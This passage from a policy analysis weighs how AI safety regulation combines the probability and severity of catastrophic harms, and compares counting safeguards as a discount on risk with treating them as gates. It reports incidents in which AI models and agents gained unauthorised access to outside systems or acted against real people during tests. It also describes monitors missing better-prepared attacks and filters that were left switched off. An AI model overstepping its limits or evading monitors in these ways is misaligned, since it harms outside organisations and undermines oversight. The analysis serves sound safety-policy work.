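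But the argument applies to far fewer outcomes than a regulator might like. B's event would kill a million people, and humanity has recovered from much worse, including the influenza pandemic of 1918. Death is also irreversible for each of A's victims. And if an outcome ends all later choice, that may only show that it is enormously bad, which a very large finite number can express. Defenders of continuity add that people accept such gambles all the time. In an example Smith quotes, many people say they wouldn't risk their lives for $10 at any odds, yet they cross the street to pick up a $10 bill.

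### A cut-off, and ten releases below it

Real estimates almost never tie exactly. Suppose analysts put the chance that A kills a million people in a year at 2 in a trillion, and the chance for C at 1 in a trillion. C now ranks above A, and the lower lines of the table don't affect the ranking. Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, so the ranking depends on noise. A strict ordering is even more open to Pascal's mugging than multiplication, which gives a harm less weight as it becomes less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats this kind of problem as one that all kinds of moral theories face.

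Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) describes three ways to apply a lexical priority when the outcome is uncertain. The decision-maker can let any probability of the worst outcome override everything else, which leads to the problem just described. They can apply the priority only when the outcome is certain, but then it almost never applies. Or they can choose a cut-off and disregard the worst outcome when its probability falls below it. Most defenders choose a cut-off because it makes ties possible again. If the cut-off is 1 in a million, A and C tie on the first line and the regulator can move on to the second.

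But a tiny difference in probability around the cut-off can decide the ranking. A 1.01-in-a-million chance of a million deaths outranks every lesser harm, while a 0.99-in-a-million chance counts for nothing. A model with the smaller chance could therefore be preferred to one with the larger, even if it were also certain to kill 9,000 people a year. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that people who ignore improbable outcomes become indifferent to differences below the cut-off. A developer would then get no credit for reducing a risk from 0.9 in a million to 0.9 in a trillion.

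The best-known objection comes from Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. (This Smith is Michael, not Martin.) Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. Morality, on the theory under test, permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing somebody who is endangering others by accident. If the cut-off is 10% and each skier has a 9% chance of being innocent, the marksman may shoot either one. The chance that at least one of the two is innocent is

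$$1-0.91^2\approx 17\%$$

so shooting both is forbidden, although each shot is permitted whether or not the marksman fires the other.

The same thing happens with AI models. Suppose ten releases each have a yearly chance of 0.9 in a million of killing a million people, independently of one another. Each passes a limit of 1 in a million. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is

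$$1-(1-0.0000009)^{10}\approx 0.000009$$

or 9 in a million, nine times the limit. Any limit that applies to one release at a time allows this, including the probability limits of the previous section. The lexical version makes it worse because it treats a risk below the cut-off as zero. A regulator who multiplied would at least count 0.9 expected deaths a year for each release and 9 for all ten.

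Huemer shows that a probability cut-off can also rule out actions individually but require them together. Suppose a donor who ranks great art above any amount of poverty relief meets two struggling artists, each with slightly less than the cut-off chance of producing a masterpiece. Supporting only one seems to be a mistake, yet supporting both seems to be a duty, because their combined chance exceeds the cut-off. Ten safety projects that each cut the chance of extinction by 0.9 in a million would raise the same problem. A government that judged them one by one could reject them all in favour of better roads, even though the whole programme would outrank the roads.

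### Attempts to repair the cut-off

One repair is to apply the cut-off to everything an agent does, or to everything that everybody does. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. Suppose the law must keep the chance of punishing an innocent person below a cut-off of 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousand times lower, at 1 in 100,000. After a million such convictions, the chance that at least one innocent person has gone to prison is over 99.99%, so the rule forbids almost any system of criminal justice. Applying the cut-off to each person's decisions separately also has odd results, because a juror who had already voted to convict in one doubtful case would need stronger evidence in the next than a new juror would.

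These objections have less force for frontier AI, because there are far fewer releases than trials and a regulator can count them. A regulator that expected ten comparable releases could allow each a chance of 0.1 in a million, much as British aviation regulators divided their allowance for catastrophic failures among a hundred possible ones. The eleventh developer might then have to wait even though its model was as safe as the other ten. Fishing quotas protect fish despite the same apparent unfairness. The greater difficulty is that the regulator has to predict how many releases there will be and decide how many years the allowance should cover. Once it has done that, it has a probability limit for the whole industry, and the lexical ordering matters only for ranking risks above the limit.

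Another repair grounds moral constraints in the status of each person. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch use it in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* to answer Jackson and Smith. Neither skier has more than a 9% chance of suffering a wrong, and the pair is not a further person who could be wronged. This is a good answer for the skiers, but Huemer shows that a limit on the risk to each person can permit mass killing in a war. Under a 10% limit, a soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent. Yet the soldier may launch a missile at a city chosen at random from ten, killing a million innocent people for certain, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10%.

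The individual approach has another weakness with AI, because the same people are exposed to every release. Under a yearly limit of 1 in a million per person, ten releases that each had a 0.9 in a million chance of killing everybody would all pass, but together they would expose each person to a risk of 9 in a million. If the event would instead kill a million people at random, the same limit would allow a single release a 1 in 125 yearly chance of causing it.

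Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, proposes judging each choice separately. If shooting the first skier is right and shooting the second is right, then doing both is right, and the combined probability is irrelevant. Tarsney admits that the verdict changes if the marksman can only hit both skiers with one bullet. That is a single choice with a 17% chance of killing an innocent person, so it is forbidden. Likewise, a company could release ten models one at a time but not in a bundle it was unable to split, even though the danger was the same, so a developer facing such a rule would always split a bundle if it could.

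Tarsney also tries to derive the cut-off from a principle called stochastic dominance. It rules out an option if some alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach at least one. For example, someone may have promised to help a friend paint a house but would rather watch a game. If keeping promises has absolute priority, the principle requires them to help when there is at least a 50% chance that they promised. This cut-off isn't arbitrary, but it is far too lax for a catastrophe. Tarsney finds it too lax even for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and offers it as a minimum requirement that other principles could tighten.

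Martin Smith bases the cut-off on abnormality instead of probability. He would ignore an outcome if it is sufficiently *abnormal*, meaning that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a sound car would need one, such as a brake failure. Handing over the one poisoned pill in a random draw from 10 million would not, since the draw could just as easily produce that pill as any other. Smith would therefore treat the risk from the drive as negligible, but not the risk from the pill, even if the two have the same probability. He gives the same answer to the $10 example, because a fatal accident while crossing the street is abnormal and losing a lottery is not.

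This solves the problem that B's developer could get under an ordinary cut-off by splitting one catastrophe into twenty scenarios, because splitting an event doesn't make its parts more abnormal. It also deals with the ten releases. If ab(*X*) is the degree of abnormality of *X*, then

$$\mathrm{ab}(X\text{ or }Y)=\min\big(\mathrm{ab}(X),\,\mathrm{ab}(Y)\big)$$

so if every one of the ten catastrophes is abnormal enough to ignore, so is the possibility that one of them happens.

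The formula sets no limit on how far ignored risks can add up. With a million separate deployments, each with a 0.9 in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 59%, and the rule could still let a company ignore it. Smith acknowledges that a probable outcome can count as negligible under his theory and calls this "troubling". The rule can also be too strict. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a very rare dangerous answer may need no more explanation than the poisoned pill. In that case a developer could never disregard it, however low its probability.

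Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that an absolutist can use orthodox expected utility. One method is to give each additional lesser harm less weight. If the first hundred-death accident counts as 1, the second as ½, the third as ¼ and so on, the total never reaches 2. A catastrophe that counts as 2 is then worse than any number of accidents. A 1% chance of the catastrophe counts as only 0.02, so a tiny probability no longer overrides everything, and the risks of ten releases add up properly. The drawback is that the victims of the tenth accident count for about a five-hundredth as much as those of the first. Smith objects to valuing people's wellbeing unequally in this way, and few regulators would want to defend it in public.

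### Orderings and gates in AI policy

AI companies sometimes write as if preventing one outcome took priority over everything else. OpenAI's and Meta's 2025 frameworks both require a halt to development of a model at the top capability level, under the conditions described earlier. These rules resemble a lexical ordering because no amount of expected revenue or medical progress is supposed to justify an exception. But they are gates rather than lexical orderings. For example, once OpenAI has met the conditions for continuing, its framework doesn't require it to choose the version of the model with the lowest remaining chance of disaster. The Seoul commitments work the same way.

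A stronger candidate appeared on 30 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they called this a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make.

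Taken literally, the sentence compares two certainties, a future without superintelligence and one in which people have lost control to it. Somebody with a lexical ordering would prefer the first. So would somebody who thought that losing control would do more harm than superintelligence would do good, but who would accept a 1% chance of losing control for a large enough benefit. The sentence is consistent with both views because it doesn't cover gambles, and every real decision to build a more capable model is a gamble.

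The rest of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* reads more like a gate. Its central proposal is a series of capability limits, each of which a lab could pass by showing sufficient safeguards. OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Under a strict ordering that puts control first, that could be right only if stopping would make losing control more likely than continuing would, perhaps because less careful developers would take the lead. OpenAI does argue that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid falling behind, but comparing the two probabilities would require estimates, and the proposal doesn't depend on any.

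Altman added, in a post quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), that the limits "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grow. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve could still stop a model. But the proposal doesn't put control strictly first. Suppose better monitoring cuts the yearly chance of losing control from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A lab that put control first would leave its models as they were and keep the lower risk. Under the proposal, a lab could use the improvement to justify building a more capable model, even if that brought the chance back up to 1 in 1,000.

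## Counting safeguards: a discount on risk or a gate of their own

A lab that uses better monitoring to justify a more capable model is treating its safeguards as a *discount* on risk. If a harm has a yearly probability *p* without a safeguard, and the safeguard stops a fraction *e* of the attempts, the remaining probability is

$$p(1-e)$$

and the developer puts this lower figure into whichever rule it uses. The alternative is to make safeguards a *gate*. They must then meet a set standard before the developer may release a dangerous ability, and a low estimate of the risk doesn't excuse the developer from meeting it.

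Companies' policies of late 2025 included both treatments, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI's staff reported how well each safeguard worked and how much risk remained, and an internal group judged whether that was good enough. Google DeepMind also judged the remaining risk. Anthropic required its safeguards to meet a set standard, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether they did. xAI listed filters and safety training, but its threshold of a hundred deaths didn't determine how good they had to be. Anthropic kept one requirement when it rewrote its policy in 2026. At its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, GovAI notes, the company commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections (filters, access controls and security) whatever its competitors do.

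### A filter for release B

Release B has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million people, and the example limit for an event of that size is 1 in a million. Suppose B's developer adds a filter and believes it stops 99% of attempts. The discount lowers the probability to 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the limit, so B passes.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the filter doesn't work at all, perhaps because of a software fault or because attackers share a way around it. If φ (phi) is the chance of total failure, the remaining probability is

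$$p\,\big[(1-\varphi)(1-e)+\varphi\big]$$

which for B comes to

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times(0.9\times 0.01+0.1)=\frac{1.09}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

B now fails, and about 92% of the remaining probability comes from the chance that the filter doesn't work. Raising *e* from 99% to 99.9% would lower the result only to 1.009 in a million. Even a filter that stopped everything when it worked would leave B on the limit, because raising *e* can't bring the result below φ*p*. Halving the chance of total failure to 5% would lower the result to about 0.6 in a million. The developer should therefore put additional money into finding out whether the filter works rather than into improving it slightly.

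The discount also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. An attacker who keeps rephrasing a request may eventually get through, as with xAI's pass mark. So *e* in the formula has to be the share of attackers the filter stops, but tests usually measure the share of messages it stops.

### Matching safeguards to abilities

Campos and colleagues use the discount on risk to set the threshold that safeguards must meet. Their framework pairs each *key risk indicator*, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, with a *key control indicator*, a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the number of conversations a month in which users get past them or a graded level of protection against theft of the model. When a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the paired control threshold. In their hypothetical example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench needs a set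 level of security to keep the risk within the developer's tolerance.

The two thresholds and the tolerance are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. If *L* is the highest probability that the developer accepts, the safeguards must satisfy

$$e\ge 1-\frac{L}{p}$$

With the limit of 1 in a million, this gives:

| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Share it must stop, if it never fails completely | Highest chance of complete failure, if it otherwise stops everything |
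|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A real safeguard has both weaknesses, so it has to do better than the figures in either column. Each time the danger rises tenfold, the figure in the middle column needs one more nine, and the developer also has to be ten times surer that the safeguard works at all.

Campos and colleagues say a developer should put development on hold if it can't reach the required control level. They expect developers mostly to treat the strength of their safeguards as largely fixed and limit the model's capabilities to match, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks. With a completely reliable 99% filter, a developer could allow a model with up to a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe before filtering. If the filter had a 10% chance of total failure, that limit would fall to about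 1 in 109,000, roughly eleven times lower.

The pairing depends on a risk model to connect a test score with a probability, and Campos and colleagues concede that this is still hard. They also expect filters and security to become insufficient once a model is dangerous enough. The developer would then need positive evidence that the model won't cause harm. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could provide such evidence with high confidence for a large language model. Their rule, if applied strictly, would stop development at that point.

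### Which safeguards come first

Safety standards also rank safeguards by kind. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for committees that write safety standards, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Ziosi and colleagues rely on this guide more than on general risk standards because its main purpose is to protect people. Under this *hierarchy of risk reduction*, the family with the swimming pool would make the pool shallower before putting up a fence, and put up a fence before a warning sign.

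If the shallower pool and the fence each prevented 90% of drownings, they would count as equally good under the discount. The shallower pool ranks higher in the hierarchy because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to lock a gate. In the formula, the two have the same *e*, but the fence has a higher φ.

For AI, leaving dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to inherently safe design. A filter corresponds to a guard, and a usage policy to a warning sign. This ranking is less secure for AI than for pools, though, because, as Campos and colleagues point out, a model that can read long documents may pick up dangerous knowledge during use even if it never learned it in training.

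Anthropic's Fable 5 relies heavily on safeguards. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, the company's restricted model, but more of its traffic passes through filters. When the filters detect a cybersecurity task, they hand it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. Counting the filters as a reduction in risk is fair as long as they run. Without them, users would have a model that scores far higher than Opus 4.8. Anthropic also used the safeguards as a gate. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic held the model back from general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready.

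### Eleven months without a filter

Developers usually combine several safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and staff who review the filter's alerts miss 1 in 10. If these misses were independent, 1 request in 1,000 would escape both. But they aren't independent, because staff can't review alerts that the filter never raised. If one fault disables both safeguards on 1% of the traffic, about 11 requests in 1,000 escape. The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's risk factors that all depend on one assumption.

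*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a fault of this kind, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025, when the company first released models with filters that block help with biological weapons, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of anything the filters would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to look at.

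Anthropic later had one of its models search everything people typed during those months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is good evidence about the 62 but weaker evidence about the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If a random sample of 30 contains nothing bad, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be bad, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty matters because Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its contractors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Dangerous users also aren't spread evenly across traffic. Someone who wants a model without filters has a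 reason to look for the 1% of traffic that has none, so the share of traffic left uncovered can greatly understate the danger.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the lapse increased the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The February report had not considered the contractor platforms. Anthropic also wrote that the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". In the formula, the discovery gave the company good reason to raise φ but no new information about *e*, the filters' accuracy when they run. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right worry. If somebody told him they had got past the filters, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the filters weren't running, rather than a way to trick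 them.

The length of such a lapse matters, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a fault disables a safeguard entirely once in ten years. If nobody notices for eleven months, the safeguard is off about 9% of the time, and B with its 99% filter ends up just above the limit. If somebody notices within a week, the safeguard is off about 0.2% of the time, and B's probability is about 1.2 in 10 million, well below the limit. A daily test that sends a harmless request through every route to check that the filter responds could lower B's probability more than years of work on the filter's accuracy.

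Anthropic dealt with another problem on the same platforms much faster. Contractors had obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only found out from an outside tip.

Barriers around a model can also fail completely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found only three of the cases. The company came across the fourth, which dated from January, while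 collecting transcripts for METR in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### What tests say about the size of the discount

Even a safeguard that is switched on may deserve less credit than its test results suggest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a retired monitor that checked an AI agent's actions and reasoning for sabotage. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, reports that the monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of successful harmful actions in standard tests, but up to 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks better and changed nothing else.

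If B's safeguard missed 0.5% of attempts, B's probability would be 1 in 20 million, and if it missed 23%, 2.3 in a million. The same safeguard would pass or fail depending on who had tested it. The study covered one monitor and 30 tasks, so its 23% can't be assumed to apply to a filter for human users. But it shows that *e* depends on the attacker as well as the safeguard, and that a developer's own test gives an upper estimate unless its testers try as hard as real attackers would. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that AISI is also much more effective than Anthropic's other testing at finding new ways past the company's filters.

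Independent tests also find large differences between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for less than $300 each, but those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard, which would be a gate. A company couldn't easily call it impractical, because it is made up of defences that other developers already use.

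Coverage matters as much as accuracy. Anthropic's monitors check all or much of the traffic from its staff's most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of certain other internal traffic in which models use tools. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad transcripts it checks, but checks only 0.2% of them, catches fewer than 1 in 500. It would have about an 83% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 bad transcripts, so it is some use against a model that misbehaves often, but almost none against a single harmful act. Mowshowitz also notes that a second stage, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, threw out most of the real alarms in two cases. A developer that quoted only the first stage's accuracy would claim too large a discount on risk.

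### When each treatment works better

The best argument for the discount is that it gives credit for every improvement, including those a gate ignores. Suppose a gate requires a filter to stop 95% of attempts at misuse. A developer at 95% gains nothing by reaching 99%, although this would cut the remaining risk by four-fifths. Another developer, at 94%, has to wait to release its model even if strict checks on its customers have already kept out nearly everyone who would misuse it.

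Gates also encourage box-ticking. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under its ASL-3 standard in autumn 2025, during the eleven months when the filters weren't running for contractors. A company that checks a gate only at release can't catch a lapse like that. Campos and colleagues want developers to monitor the control indicators continuously, which would help if the monitoring doesn't depend on the same setting as the filters.

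The argument for a gate is that a higher efficacy figure is easy to claim but hard to support. Changing the figure from 99% to 99.9% makes the estimated risk ten times smaller. But to be 95% confident that a safeguard stops at least 99% of attempts, testers need about 300 independent attempts without a success, and for 99.9% they need about 3,000. Those results also apply only to the kinds of attack they tried, on the routes they tested. A gate can instead require measures that an inspector can confirm, such as a filter on every route, a daily check that it is running, and an outside team that failed to get past it.

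AISI imposed a gate on itself after agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It resumed most testing around the end of September. AISI based the condition on a list of controls rather than an estimated probability, which makes sense for an organisation that had just found its earlier expectations to be wrong.

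The discount works best for harms that are attempted often and that victims can recover from, such as ordinary fraud. The developer can count the attempts that got through, notice within weeks that a filter has stopped working, and correct *e*. For B, the accident record would almost certainly stay empty even if the filter had failed completely. A gate is safer for B because the developer can inspect the safeguard directly. A regulator that still wanted a discount for B could limit how much credit any safeguard gets, similar to the safety margin in the EU's code of practice.

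How much the choice matters also depends on how capable the model is. A generous discount makes little difference when a model can't do much harm anyway. Jurkovic and colleagues gave this limited capacity for harm as their main reason for thinking the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. As models become more capable, the result depends more on *e* and φ.

For a model with published weights, a filter on the developer's servers should not count under either treatment, since anyone can run the model without it. The developer can count only safeguards inside the model, and has to assume that some users will try to remove them through further training.

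## What laws and codes require

As of late 2026, the law leaves developers largely free to decide how to account for safeguards and how to combine likelihood with severity. The EU, California and New York have each adopted rules for frontier models, and thresholds are central to all of them. But none sets a maximum probability that a developer may accept for a harm of a given size.

### The EU's definition of risk

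Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. The wording is almost identical to that of ISO/IEC Guide 51. The Act doesn't specify whether to multiply probability and severity, place them on a grid or set a separate limit for each.

Article 56 also requires measures against *systemic risk* to be proportionate to the risk and to take its severity and probability into account. Systemic risk is, roughly, large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Proportionality doesn't settle the question either. If effort should be proportionate to expected harm, releases A, B and C should get the same amount. If it should be proportionate to the worst outcome, B should get 10,000 times as much as A.

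*Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept*, a project description from researchers in Karlsruhe, points out that the Act's definition of risk implies that risk can be quantified, but the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which call for qualitative judgement. There is no agreed unit for measuring discrimination that a developer could multiply by a probability.

### The code of practice, step by step

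A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Developers can follow it to comply with the Act or find another way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on systemic risk, which has six main steps:

1. *Identify the risks.* Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer writes scenarios for each.
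2. *Analyse them.* The developer tests the model, gathers outside information such as incident records, works out how the harm could come about, and estimates its probability and severity.
3. *Set acceptance criteria.* These are mainly tiers of risk, each with the safeguards it would require.
4. *Apply the criteria, with a safety margin.*
5. *Proceed only if the risks are acceptable.*
6. *Report to the AI Office*, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

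In the second step, the developer must include likelihood in its estimate. It can express the estimate in words or numbers, as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format. The examples include a one-word rating such as "critical", a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high", and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. The code puts a multiplication sign between the members of each pair but calls the result a matrix, so the sign doesn't seem to mean that developers should multiply them. The formats also differ greatly in how much they reveal, since a distribution for B would show the chance of a million deaths and a rating of "critical" would not.

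Likelihood becomes optional in the third step. For the four compulsory risks, the developer must define tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and may add estimates of risk or the model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. It may replace the tiers with different criteria only for other risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable.

Suppose a developer estimates that a biological attack with its model's help is unlikely but would be very severe. The model has reached the developer's second tier, which requires filters and customer checks. Both are in place, and the developer judges the risk acceptable. If the analysis had found the attack likely, the tier and its safeguards would have been the same, because in practice the tier depends on the model's capability. The developer must consider its analysis when it decides, so it would have to explain why those safeguards were still enough. But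 the code doesn't specify how much a higher probability should count against the model.

Each set of tiers must also include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI, which has signed the code, had only two levels in its 2025 framework, and Astra reached the upper one in cybersecurity. Read literally, the code would require a third. The requirement makes developers plan ahead, and they must also estimate when they will reach the next tier. But the top tier isn't necessarily a permanent stop, since a developer can add another above it.

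The code is stricter about offsets between different risks. Each identified risk and the overall risk must be acceptable, so a very safe result on cyberattacks can't make up for a bad one on biological weapons. For signatories, this settles whether one unacceptable risk is enough to make a model unacceptable, which Ziosi and colleagues found to be an open question for frontier AI. The code gives no method for calculating the overall risk, so the developer decides how to add up several small risks and whether the total is too high.

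The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that people circumvent or switch off its safeguards. The last possibility includes both a filter that misses some attacks and one that isn't running, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms. For example, a developer that expects danger to begin when a model solves 60% of a set of test tasks might treat the tier as reached at 50%. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so one percentage point might also be defensible.

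If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development, release and use, and the code counts the developer's own use. The developer must also give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold. The Office doesn't have to approve it first. The full report is normally due by the day of release, but the Office can let a developer acting in good faith send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later.

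One part of the code uses marginal risk. A developer has lighter duties for a model that is at least about as safe as a *safe reference model*. For instance, the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the code came out, even if it never went through the six steps, as long as the developer knows it well enough and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A weak reference model would make a new model look safer than it is.

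### Enforcement by late 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, require safeguards and have a model taken off the market. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission describes informal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

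The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and lawyers disagree about how far the law reaches, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). If the Act doesn't cover such cases, the code's rule on internal use would then be only a voluntary promise.

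By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the questions, which include how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The newsletter also describes an open letter that urged the EU to go further if necessary, with evaluations, market removals and fines. The Commission seems to have still been asking questions, so no developer had yet learned from a decision what it would reject.

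### California's floor of 50 people

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", according to the enacted text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). The California State Assembly's analysis adds that the developer's activities with the model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

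The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Goodwin (2025), another law firm, notes that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and lawful federal government activity.

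If the two floors are treated as equivalent, they value each person killed or seriously injured at $20 million. They also gate severity. A model could contribute to 100 separate incidents a year with 40 deaths in each, for a total of 4,000 deaths, without any one incident reaching the floor. Release A is above the floor, although its expected harm is 10 deaths a year.

The law sets no such figure for likelihood. "Foreseeable" excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the law doesn't specify whether a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 is trivial.

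Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. It must explain how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards based on those assessments, and how they review the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. According to the bill digest on CalMatters, the framework must also cover the developer's approach to national and international standards. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

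California, like the EU, bases its rules on capability thresholds, but it does not impose a general duty to stop when the risk is unacceptable. Instead, a company must follow its own framework and publish a reason for any material change. If the framework promises to halt at a 1 in a million chance of mass death, the state can hold the company to that until the framework changes. The state can enforce much less against a company that promises only to use its judgement.

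### New York's amended law

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, contained almost the same rule in a different form. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the bill also required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. If "probable" meant more likely than not, even A's accident would fail that test in any single year, though it would pass over a decade. Courts often read the phrase more loosely.

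The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text drops the ban on release. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the law now defines catastrophic risk as California's does and requires identical frameworks. The severity floor is therefore again more than 50 people or $1 billion, and the likelihood test "foreseeable and material". Davis Polk says both laws require developers to explain their approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk.

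New York has a new oversight office within its financial regulator. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the office can adopt rules to implement the law. The office might use that power to explain what probability counts as material, but a rule capping risk would probably go beyond a transparency law.

All three jurisdictions use exact numbers in their rules. The EU presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶. The two states also define severity in deaths and dollars. Only likelihood is described entirely in words, although the severity figure can't determine how much risk is acceptable without it.

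### Federal, Chinese and international standards

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. So far it has no rule for combining likelihood and severity. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Those standards could include such a rule, but controls and audits can also work without one, since an auditor can check that a company followed its procedure without checking whether the procedure accepts too much risk.

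The federal government also reviews frontier models under a framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it, so outsiders can't tell whether it multiplies likelihood and severity or gates them separately. A discussion draft of a federal law from Rep. Obernolte's office includes a definition that refers to the "magnitude of the model's anticipated benefits and catastrophic risks". The magnitude of a risk could mean its severity alone or its severity and likelihood together, so the draft would need to define the term to be applied consistently.

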